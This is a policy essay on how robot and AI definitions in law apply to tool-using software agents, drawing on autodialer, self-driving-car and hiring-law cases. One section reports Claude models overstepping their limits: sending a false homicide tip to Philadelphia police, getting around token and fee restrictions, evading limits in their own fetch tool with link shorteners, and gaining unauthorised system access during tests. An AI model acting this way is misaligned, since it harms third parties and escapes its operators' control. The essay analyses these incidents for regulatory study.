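The form-filling agent is a good test case because it has no moving parts. Of seven duties that laws on machines, drones and vehicles commonly impose, only event logging would suit it without much change.

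### The case against definitions

In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley argue that robots and AI may have no right definition. Experts have not agreed on one, and the technology changes so quickly that even a careful definition may soon be too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), a commentary on their article, suggests that a definition of AI written ten years earlier would probably have missed modern neural networks. It also raises the question of whether a human driver who follows a phone's directions should count as partly a robot.

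Some of the examples of laws that misfired are less worrying than others. Under an American cybersecurity statute from the 1980s, "a surprisingly large number of refrigerators" are technically "federal interest computers". The statute makes it a crime to break into such computers, so the label burdens intruders without imposing any duty on the refrigerator's owner.

California's law on bots defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Casey and Lemley warn that a smartphone could turn its owner into a bot under this definition. For example, an account might qualify if an app posts its owner's running times to it every morning. *I Smell a Bot*, an article in the Houston Law Review, describes the definition as fairly narrow because it depends on an account's outward behavior and not on the type of software.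 That excludes programs that run no account, but it doesn't exclude the account with the running times.

The federal vehicle standards presume that only humans drive, so their idea of a driver is instead too narrow. Since the law requires a driver, this narrow definition restricts more cars than a broader one would. Some states also required every car to have a driver, and Insurance Journal notes that companies therefore had to seat people in the self-driving cars they were testing.

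A broad definition can also cover ordinary products. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a law meant for warehouse robots could accidentally regulate robot vacuum cleaners. Stanford CIS's *Bots of the Internet, Reveal Yourselves!* reports that luxury carmakers protested when Nevada's first definition of an autonomous vehicle covered features they already sold.

### The phone that was nearly an autodialer

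In 1991, the US Congress restricted calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system". Equipment counts as such a system if it has the capacity to dial numbers and to "store or produce" them "using a random or sequential number generator". Telemarketers then used such generators to call numbers they knew nothing about.

Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but he kept receiving text messages from Facebook warning that someone had tried to log in to one. Facebook's system sent them automatically to a number stored in its database, without using a number generator. Duguid sued, arguing that the definition's words about a generator applied only to "produce" and not to "store". On that reading, the definition covered any equipment that could store numbers and dial them.

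The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the Court relied first on grammar, since a phrase at the end of a list of verbs normally applies to all of them. Its second reason was that Duguid's reading covered too much, which Justice Sotomayor compared to using a chainsaw where Congress had meant to use a scalpel. Almost every modern mobile phone can store and dial numbers, so an ordinary owner could have faced a penalty of up to $1,500 per call for using speed dial or sending an automatic text reply.

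The Court's reading protected phone owners but excluded the equipment that telemarketers now use. Predictive dialling systems use stored consumer data to select whom to call and do not need a number generator. Duguid warned of a "torrent of robocalls", and the Court replied that updating the statute was up to Congress.

Much of the trouble came from the word "capacity", which would have made a phone an autodialer because of what it could do, even if its owner never used it that way. A similar test would work even worse for tool-using agents. Suppose a law covered any software "with the capacity to control an aircraft". The form-filling agent runs on the same model as the drone-flying agent and would need only one more entry in its list of tools to fly a drone, so a regulator could argue that it has the capacity. A court might exclude it by counting only the tools connected at the time of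 sale, but a developer could then avoid the law by selling the drone-flying agent with its drone tool switched off.

The same statute also restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". This restriction describes what the caller does, and the Court's decision left it intact. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission took the position that it covers AI-generated voices, which Congress did not have in mind in 1991.

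### Regulating conduct, and the problem of advance warning

This is close to what Casey and Lemley recommend. They first propose that laws regulate behaviour instead of things ("verbs, not nouns"), as the BOTS Act on ticket sales already does. Where a law must distinguish robots from everything else, they recommend deciding case by case. They call this "Turing's Razor" after Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its behaviour. They offer six functional criteria for these decisions and think courts are generally better placed than legislators to apply them. If a law still needs a definition, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

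The first proposal works well for rules about harm that has already happened, but less well for duties that a company must perform before selling a product. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act takes its method of assessment before sale from European product safety law. The German government's page *AI standardisation* lists legal certainty for manufacturers as the main benefit of following officially recognised standards. A manufacturer cannot have that certainty without knowing whether the law applies to its product.

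Suppose two people plan to launch a form-filling agent in March, in a country where every "robot" needs an outside assessment and only courts decide what a robot is. They need to know in January whether their agent counts as one. If a court ruled three years later that it did, thousands of people would already have used the agent. A cautious developer would pay for the assessment just in case and a careless one would not, so the uncertainty would cost the cautious developer more.

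*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) treats a clear definition as a legal requirement. The EU's Court of Justice has held that people must be able to know precisely what obligations a rule imposes on them, and American courts can strike down a statute if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning. Schuett argues that leaving the definition to judges would not avoid the problem, because their decisions would have to meet the same requirements. Schuett accepts that lawyers trained in continental Europe, Schuett included, tend to prefer written definitions, while lawyers in common-law countries are more used to letting courts develop them.

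Courts may also not interpret an overly broad definition well or quickly. After reviewing decades of American cases, Calo concluded that judges mostly hold poor and increasingly outdated views about robots. The Supreme Court did not settle the meaning of the autodialer definition until 30 years after Congress wrote it.

The proposal to rely on regulators partly addresses this objection. Regulators would still decide case by case, but they can look at a design and reply before the company builds it, as the US traffic safety agency did when Google asked who the "driver" of its car would be. However, the agency needs enough staff to answer, and other developers may not know whether the answer applies to them.

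Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, trusts regulators less. Dickinson argues that American rule-making now involves so many procedures that agencies avoid it and issue informal guidance instead, for which they are less accountable. Dickinson would mostly leave new technology to general law on contracts, injuries and fraud, which courts can extend one dispute at a time. Under that approach, the developers in the example would not need to know whether their agent is a robot, because nobody would have to certify it.

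But general law mostly applies after the harm is done. That may be tolerable when an agent orders too many oats, but it is much less tolerable when a robot arm can crush a worker. Even in the first case, general law offers less protection than Dickinson's argument implies, because it limits claims for purely economic loss.

### Seven machine duties applied to a form-filling agent

Suppose a legislature extended its machine rules to "any system that senses, processes and acts", and someone used the form-filling agent to claim a disability benefit. The table shows how seven common duties would apply in this case.

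| Duty | Purpose for a machine | For the form-filling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Let investigators reconstruct an accident | Transfers |
| Emergency stop | Halts dangerous movement | Needs translating |
| Remote identification | Shows people nearby whose drone is overhead | Needs translating |
| Incident reports | Tell a regulator about injuries and damage | Needs translating |
| Third-party assessment | Checks the design before sale | Needs translating |
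| Physical guarding | Keeps people away from moving parts | Makes no sense |
| Licensed operator | Ensures the person in charge is competent | Makes no sense for a private user |

Logging is easy because the agent's software already records every step. But unlike a robot arm's log of positions and speeds, the agent's log contains the user's diagnosis and bank details, so a long retention period would itself create a privacy risk.

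An emergency stop on a robot arm interrupts its movement, which usually leaves it safe. Software can halt an agent that submits forms by refusing further tool calls, but the main harm happens when the agent submits a form, and stopping it afterwards does not withdraw the form. Stopping it too early could make the user miss a deadline. A pause before submission would do more good than an emergency stop.

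A drone's remote identification signal includes its position, but a benefits office would learn nothing useful from the position of a server running software that fills in a claimant's form. The office might find it useful to know that software completed the form. However, the form already names the claimant, and telling the office about the software might make officials more suspicious of people who need such help.

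Incident reporting rules would apply to the agent but might never require a report, because the usual triggers are injuries, airbag deployments or a certain amount of property damage. An agent that wrongly withdraws a benefit claim causes none of these directly. The legislature would need to add a trigger, such as a submission the user did not approve. The reporting deadline should also run from the date the mistake is discovered, since a claimant may learn of it only when the payments stop.

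An outside assessor could give the agent 1,000 sample claims and count the wrong answers. The result would apply only to that version of the model and those forms, and either could change the following week. The law would therefore have to specify when the developer must repeat the test. Repeated testing is hard to justify for an agent that mostly renews library cards.

The last two duties are hard to apply to software. Limiting the files an agent can open is a different task from fencing off a moving arm, even if developers call such limits "guardrails", and an inspector who measures gaps in fences cannot check it. People don't need a licence to fill in their own benefit forms by hand, and requiring one to use software would remove help from those who most need it. A company that files thousands of claims for other people might reasonably need a licence because it represents them, whether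 or not it uses an agent.

Applying a human driver's duties to a machine can take new legislation, as California found with traffic tickets. According to the Daily Journal, police who caught a driverless car breaking traffic rules said their citation books had no box for "robot". Officers can leave a parking ticket on any car, but for a moving violation they have to accuse a person. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must report to the state within 72 hours. Broadening the definition of "driver" would not have created this notice, determined who receives it or set the reporting deadline.

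### What overlapping coverage costs

A system can also fall under two laws that each make sense but require much of the same work. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the EU's decision to move machinery out of the AI Act's main system saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members include 120 corporations, and it had led an industry letter asking for the change.

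It bases the figure on *European AI Standards*, for which Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, attributes the study to the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm. Both organisations represent people who would gain from rules that are cheaper to follow. However, Kilian also runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and Ebel worked there too, so not all of the authors' interests lie in less testing.

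Interviews with 23 organisations are a weak basis for estimating a typical cost, though they can show what companies find difficult. "Up to" €600,000 is a maximum, which is hard to reconcile with "typical". The study lists double regulation and the annual cost of following standards as separate problems, and DIGITALEUROPE does not say in its statement how much of its figure comes from doing the same work twice. The actual saving also depends on the AI rules that the Commission still has to write for machinery.

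DIGITALEUROPE also mentions a projection that the AI Act would cut AI investment by nearly 20 percent. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published that figure in July 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. The projection was based on a draft and does not measure what has happened since.

Even so, the basic complaint is credible, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and so weighs more on small firms. A €600,000 bill would take 30 percent of annual revenue for a company with €2 million in sales, but 0.06 percent for one with €1 billion. This supports Dickinson's argument that technology-specific rules tend to protect established companies. Kilian and colleagues add that participation in standards-writing committees is unbalanced, and that smaller firms often lack the resources to join.

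They also found that companies would have about six months to apply the finished standards but needed at least twelve. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, which should ease that problem.

None of these figures measures the cost of regulating tool-using agents. The €600,000 figure might be relevant to a company that sells a robot arm with an AI safety function, but it isn't relevant to the form-filling agent, which is not machinery and is not high-risk in ordinary use. Kilian and colleagues cite an assumption that only 10 to 20 percent of AI companies in the EU develop or distribute high-risk systems.

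### When a broad definition does little harm

Defenders of broad definitions can reply that coverage matters little if the duties depend on risk. Schuett called the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act an "empty shell" because the proposal's lists of techniques and high-risk uses set the real limits. The final Act dropped the list of techniques but kept the list of uses. It therefore covers the form-filling agent but imposes few duties on its developer in ordinary use. When the EU narrowed the term "safety component" in 2026, it likewise reduced the number of systems with heavy duties without changing the definition of AI.

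California's bot law also combines a broad definition with a narrow prohibition. According to the National Law Review, using a bot is unlawful only if someone intends to mislead a person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so influence a sale or a vote. Disclosing that it is a bot protects the user from liability. The account that posts running times may be a bot, but its owner isn't breaking this law. The autodialer law made no such distinction, so if ordinary phones had counted as autodialers, their owners would have faced the same penalties as telemarketers.

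A broad definition can therefore work for many laws if they grade their duties, but only if the boundary between the grades is clearer than the definition itself. Otherwise, people who know that the law covers their system may still not know which duties apply. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, for example, a small developer of a general-purpose agent may find it harder to judge whether the agent is high-risk than whether it is AI. The duties in the lowest grade must also suit everything the definition covers. A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI meets this condition, but a duty to fit physical guards doesn't, because it makes no sense for software.

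Dickinson warns that officials may enforce technology laws selectively, and a broad definition gives them more people to choose from. Grading duties by risk reduces this danger if it exempts low-risk systems, but not if it keeps the duty for them and relies on officials to ignore minor cases.

Finally, another legislature may copy the definition without the grades. The broad American definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) causes no problems in a law on research. If a state borrowed it for a law requiring a licence to operate any artificial intelligence, a person would need a licence to ask a chatbot for shopping advice.

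## What goes wrong when a definition covers too little?

When a definition covers too little, the company that could prevent a failure has no legal duty to look for it, and the people affected may never hear of it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several such failures by its Claude models on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms that it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

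One of these incidents involved a real form-filling agent, and no robot law covered it.

### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic had assigned its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July 2026 it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the tip form and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website didn't contain a description of the perpetrator.

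Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Like a statute that is too narrow, the instructions listed forbidden acts but omitted the one that mattered.

The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. But they looked only after Anthropic notified them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates that notice to 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Press accounts put the delay at two months, though 81 days passed between the tip and the notice.

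Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it began changing how it trains its models. The company attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the tip well, because no restriction was blocking the model.

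### What if a robot had done it?

The closest physical equivalent is probably a self-driving car on a public road that does something its developer did not intend. California, where Anthropic is based, regulates such cars in some detail.

| Duty | Self-driving car in California | Anthropic's web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A state permit before testing on public roads | None needed to test on public websites |
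| Logging | Cars approved for public use must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Probably none, though Anthropic keeps transcripts |
| Reporting | Serious crashes to the federal regulator, generally within five days | Probably none for this incident |
| Stopping | The state can suspend the permit | Anthropic decided for itself |

Regulators have used the power to suspend a permit. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, partly because it believed the company had not shown officials all of the video. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. Regulators could penalize that omission only because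 the law required Cruise to report the crash.

However, giving the agent a body would not have been enough to bring the Philadelphia tip under these rules. If a humanoid robot had walked into a police station and typed the same words at a public terminal, nobody would have had to file a report, because there was no crash. A legislature that added software agents to its definition of a robot but kept the usual reporting triggers would still not have learned of the tip.

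The laws written for AI developers have the same limitation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers events such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A tip in a spam folder is far less serious. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but defines them by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

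Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the problem, so even a strict reporting deadline that ran from the day the developer became aware of it would not have shortened that part. A logging duty would not have helped either, because the record already existed and the difficulty was finding one bad action in it.

An earlier search gives an idea of the scale of that problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts, including one that recorded a January 2026 incident Anthropic discovered only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million, about one in 52, for Claude to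 review.

A duty to stop is therefore the duty most likely to have prevented the false tip. For example, a rule could bar an agent from submitting a form to a public authority without a person's approval.

### Uber and Tesla at the edge of a definition

A company that knows what a legal definition covers can choose whether to fall within it. On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an employee behind the wheel. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and 20 companies had one, but Uber had not applied.

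California law defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber argued that its cars fell outside this definition because they needed monitoring, which made them no more autonomous than a Tesla running its Autopilot driver-assistance system.

The refusal may have had more to do with the permit's other conditions than with its fee, which at $150 was hardly a deterrent. A permit holder had to have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent bond, train its test drivers, report collisions within ten days, and publish each year how often people had taken over from the software.

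The state's Department of Motor Vehicles rejected the argument and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit, and obtained a California permit in March 2017. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the test driver, who had been looking at a phone, but listed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Nobody can know whether California's permit conditions would have prevented the death.

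California's definition was arguably broad enough, since the state enforced it within days. But its reference to monitoring let Uber argue that its cars fell outside the definition, and a less confident regulator might have agreed.

Tesla has a stronger case that its system falls outside California's rules on autonomous vehicles. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) feature can steer, brake and follow a route through a city while the driver watches. Tesla classifies this as Level 2, the engineers' category for systems that a human must supervise, and California's rules start at Level 3. In letters from 2020 and 2021, Tesla told the state that its city-driving feature was outside the rules. Customers can therefore use the feature on public roads without a testing permit, and Tesla does not have to file the state's reports on autonomous testing. Federal rules still require Tesla to report serious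 crashes, but not less serious ones.

In 2025 Tesla ran two passenger services with closely related software but treated only one as automated driving. In Austin, an employee sat in the passenger seat, and Tesla reported the cars' crashes to the federal regulator as those of an automated driving system. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla lacked the permits to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles, an employee sat in the driver's seat and the service operated under an ordinary charter licence.

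Moving a person from the passenger seat to the driver's seat can serve a real purpose. An attentive driver can prevent a crash, and the law can hold that driver responsible. The classification causes trouble when drivers trust the software too much, because a feature that requires the driver to supervise it stays at Level 2 even if the driver is asleep.

Other laws have partly filled the gap. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention, under defect rules that apply to any car. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance systems deceptively, as the department had alleged in 2022. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using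 the word "Autopilot" in its marketing there. The ruling changed what Tesla could call its features but not their automation level, so the testing rules still did not apply.

The two companies show that firms have a real incentive to arrange their products around a threshold, but two examples are too few to show how often firms do so. An agent developer would find it easier to respond to this incentive than a carmaker would, because adding an approval button costs much less than putting a person in every car.

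### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software with no body. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell job applicants about the tool. The definition covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" a human decision.

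The city's rules define those words narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. It doesn't cover an employer that treats a model's score as one of several equally weighted factors, even if the score usually determines who gets an interview.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* does not conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit does not use such a tool, has decided that its tool is outside the definition, or is ignoring its duties. The title refers to this uncertainty.

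These figures are now dated, and a later official audit suggests another cause. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller examined how the city had enforced the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints in two years. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

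The narrow definition explains part of the result, but nobody has measured how much. The Comptroller's findings suggest that some employers failed to comply even when the law probably covered them, and weak enforcement explains that better than the definition does. Employers may also have preferred fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation to publishing an unflattering audit. But the definition made enforcement harder, because an employer that posted no audit could claim that its managers gave a score too little weight for the law to apply, and only the employer knew how much weight they gave it.

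A hiring agent would make that defence even easier. It could rank the applicants, draft the reasons and leave a manager to click "approve". The employer could then describe the ranking as one consideration among many. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI would rule out that defence.

### One model, in and out of coverage

Hiring software tends to keep the same function, but a tool-using agent can come under a law when someone connects a device to it and fall outside that law when they disconnect the device, even though the model hasn't changed.

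An agent might spend the morning on its user's tax forms, be connected to a drone at noon for a 12-minute flight, and then book a dentist appointment. Drone law applies only during the flight. If the agent submitted a tax form that morning without waiting for the required approval, no rule would require anyone to record that as a safety problem, even though a pilot about to rely on the same model would want to know about it.

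Anthropic's report makes this concern less hypothetical because it describes Claude using link shorteners to evade a limit in its own tool. A drone developer might similarly limit an agent to waypoints inside a permitted area. It is uncertain whether the model would try to get around that limit, because behaviour on the web may not carry over to flying. But the web incidents are some evidence of what it might do, and no such evidence is produced or collected under drone law.

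Gardhouse and colleagues describe the general problem as "artifact-centric" governance. The AI Act classifies a model or system in advance, but an agent's risk also depends on its tools, permissions and setting, which can change later. Adding a tool can therefore make an agent riskier without creating any new legal duties.

Robot laws do better than the AI Act in one respect, because connecting a drone to an agent makes drone law apply. Their weakness is that only the connection triggers them, so each time they disregard what the agent did before it was connected.

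### When several companies share a system

A developer can also divide an agent so that no part meets the definition. For example, a law might cover any "device or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on them". One company sells a program that reads camera images and recommends movements but cannot move anything. Another sells a connector that passes commands to a robot arm but decides nothing. A third sells the arm. Only the buyer has a system that senses, decides and acts, and the buyer may be a small workshop that cannot test any of it.

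Companies can produce this result without intending to, since most software is made of parts from different suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risk or responsibility for it. They consider the companies that supply an agent's tools the hardest cases. These companies provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system, so they fall outside the AI Act's main roles, even though their tools may be what makes an agent dangerous. The Act mostly relies on contracts between these suppliers and the companies that use their tools.

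The security incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September show how responsibility can become unclear even between two organisations. An outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with the partner. A homeowner who connects an agent to an oven through somebody else's app is less likely to notice such a mistake than two organisations that specialised in this work.

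Some laws make one party responsible for a whole machine. European machinery law treats whoever assembles the machine as its manufacturer, and British law on self-driving cars requires one named company to answer for the whole vehicle. These laws work because each starts from a finished physical product that somebody sells, assembles or submits for approval. A software agent may never exist as a finished product before it is used. The user may be the first to combine its parts, by clicking "connect", and each supplier can truthfully say that its own part worked as described.

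### Do other laws fill the gap?

Dickinson's preference for general law is partly justified here, because tort law (the rules on compensation for wrongful harm), contract law, consumer protection law and computer-crime statutes apply whether or not anything counts as a robot. A company cannot escape negligence law by moving an employee to another seat, which is an advantage over special definitions. These general laws also give companies a reason to prevent accidents they would expect to pay for.

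A verdict against Tesla is good evidence for this view, because Autopilot's Level 2 status did not protect the company from liability. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

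To get this remedy, the injured people had to know that a Tesla had hit them, have losses large enough to justify years of litigation, and obtain evidence. *The Washington Post* reported that Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, whereas a duty to preserve the data and give it to a regulator could have made it available in weeks.

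The Philadelphia tip meets almost none of these conditions. The police did not know a machine had written to them, and they lost too little to sue over. If the tip had led detectives to question an innocent person, that person would have had a more serious complaint but probably no way to find out where the tip came from.

Criminal law fits the event badly for another reason. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. The tip's wording closely matches this, but the offence requires someone who knows they have no information, and apparently no person at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. Prosecutors could use this offence against a person who told an agent to send false tips, but would struggle to use it against a company whose instructions merely failed to forbid them.

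Computer-misuse law has a similar limit. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and private claims under it usually require a loss of at least $5,000. The police had opened their form to the public, so it would be hard to call filling it in unauthorised access. Getting around a fee or a token is closer to what the statute prohibits, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a person intended it.

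The statute is more useful against a company that deliberately sends agents where a website's owner does not want them. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser can shop for users. A federal judge found in March 2026 that Amazon was likely to succeed, because the agent entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the judge's order on hold the same month. An agent that had permission to enter the website but bought the wrong thing would raise no issue under this statute.

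Contract and consumer law help people who have dealt with the developer. The owner of a buying agent can complain that the agent ignored an advertised spending limit, and a consumer regulator can act against the advertisement. These laws do little for someone who has no contract with the developer and has never seen its advertising, such as the Philadelphia police or a neighbour whose kitchen catches fire.

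Safety duties work differently because they apply before anyone is harmed. A permit, test or required approval step applies to every agent in the category, including those that would never have caused harm. Such duties are therefore wasteful for trivial risks and most valuable where harm is severe, hard to trace or spread so thinly that nobody sues. For example, an agent that costs a million users $5 each causes $5 million in losses but perhaps no individual lawsuits.

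A different objection, from Gardhouse and colleagues, is that the main problem with agents is "regulatory fit", not scope. The Philadelphia incident largely supports them, because an agent can fall under the AI Act and still send a false tip that nobody has to report. They also doubt that regulators have the capacity to monitor agents. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025, and Anthropic needed its own model to review the millions of transcripts its search had flagged.

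## How could a definition be written to reach the agents that matter?

A definition is most likely to cover the right agents if it depends on what an agent's tools let it do without a person's approval. Having a body and general autonomy are less reliable criteria. None of four recent proposals takes this approach entirely, but each contains a useful part of it.

Legislators have started to define agents. Senator Warner's office, in a summary of its draft *AI AGENT Act* (2026), counts a system as an AI agent if it perceives its surroundings, pursues a set goal and makes decisions largely unsupervised, whether it acts autonomously or follows "preestablished rules or objectives". This definition doesn't require a body, so it covers the buying agent, but because it includes systems that follow preestablished rules, it probably covers a thermostat too. That breadth may do little harm in the draft,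 which is about competition between suppliers of agents, but a safety law that copied the definition could burden thermostat makers.

A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1106, a 2026 bill on identifying agentic AI, quotes the bill's author as similarly worried that the state could over-regulate or under-regulate these tools without clearer distinctions. Casey and Lemley prefer to avoid definitions where possible, but a duty that applies before an agent goes on sale needs one.

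### Separating the controller from the body

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) offers legislators two sets of definitions to combine. One describes hardware, such as legged robots and robot arms, and the other sorts control systems by how much of the planning the software does.

The foundation breaks a robot's work into three layers. A motion is a single physical movement. An action, such as picking up a cup, is a sequence of motions, and a task, such as loading a dishwasher, is a sequence of actions. In a non-autonomous system, a human plans both the motions and the actions. A low-autonomy system plans its own motions but follows sequences of actions that someone specified in advance. A high-autonomy system generates sequences of actions that "were not individually pre-specified by a human" and decides which objects to interact with.

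Because the same arm can run different software, the foundation suggests three ways to write a law:

- It can cover "a robot operating under a high-autonomy control system". An old arm would come under the law when its owner connected an agent.
- It can cover a robot *capable* of running such a system. The foundation notes that action planning tolerates delay and could in theory run in the cloud, so almost any arm with a network connection might qualify. The word "capacity" caused the same trouble in the autodialer law.
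- It can cover "a high-autonomy robotic control system" by itself. The law would then apply to a developer that sells no hardware.

The last option improves on definitions that cover software only as part of a machine. It is also less over-inclusive than the foundation's definition of "robot", which covers most 3D printers and computer-controlled milling machines. The last option would exclude a printer that follows a file, because such a printer has no high-autonomy control system.

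The definition of the software still requires a physical robot. A control system is the software and firmware "that govern a robot's behavior", and a robot must be an actuated mechanical system. An action is a sequence of motions, and a motion is a physical movement of a robot. The buying agent therefore performs no action in this sense when it places an order. To cover it, a drafter would have to rewrite all these definitions, not just replace the word "robot" in one of them.

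The foundation leaves out aircraft and motor vehicles because it expects other laws to regulate them. An oven does not handle objects or move around, so the definition also excludes the home-device agent. Of the six test cases, it covers only the robot-controlling agent.

The wording also leaves some doubt about whether it covers certain robots. A four-legged robot that patrols a warehouse with a camera may plan its own route without choosing any objects to interact with, unless filming an object counts as interacting with it. If one company's agent plans the actions while another company's program moves the joints, each company could argue that it supplies only part of a control system.

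### Grading agents by autonomy

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, is mainly about who should pay when an agent causes harm. It expands a workshop paper in which Smakman, Soder and colleagues (2024) proposed an autonomy scale for agents. Both draw on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which relieves a car's user of responsibility for how the car drives itself. The Act has a single threshold, its self-driving test, so the scale's five levels adapt British law rather than copy it.

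An agent's level depends on how general its functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools. The brief then suggests roughly who should be liable.

| Level | The agent | Who would mostly be liable |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Performs narrow tasks under substantial supervision | The user |
| 3 | Has more freedom, but the user is still largely in charge | The user in the main text; starting to shift to developers in the summary |
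| 4 | Leaves the user with less control | Increasingly the developers |
| 5 | Decides and acts with minimal human involvement | The developers, possibly even if they took reasonable care |

"Developers" here includes the company that trained the model and the company that built the software around it. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible, so that an injured person would not have to work out which one made the mistake. The scale could also encourage safer design. If Level 5 agents had to meet a higher standard of care, a developer might add an approval step for payments to bring its agent down to Level 3 or 4.

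The most serious objection is that driving is one bounded task, while an agent's tasks are open-ended. A person in a car has given up control when they no longer steer, accelerate or brake. Nobody has written an equivalent list of actions for an agent that may both book a dentist appointment and appeal against a tax bill. Interface acknowledges that cars operate in a "somewhat bounded domain" and leaves the list for further research.

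Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this matters for testing because regulators certify self-driving vehicles for a specific activity, whereas agentic AI is a general-purpose technology. They distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose how to reach the goal. A car told to go to the station can choose among a few routes, but an agent told to get a benefit restored could write to the office, file an appeal or submit a false statement.

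Britain also authorises a car before relieving its user of responsibility. Interface points out that nobody authorises agents this way, so their users have no official assurance of safety. Relieving users of all liability at Level 5 could also encourage them to deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. The brief therefore proposes leaving users some responsibility for choosing and supervising an agent.

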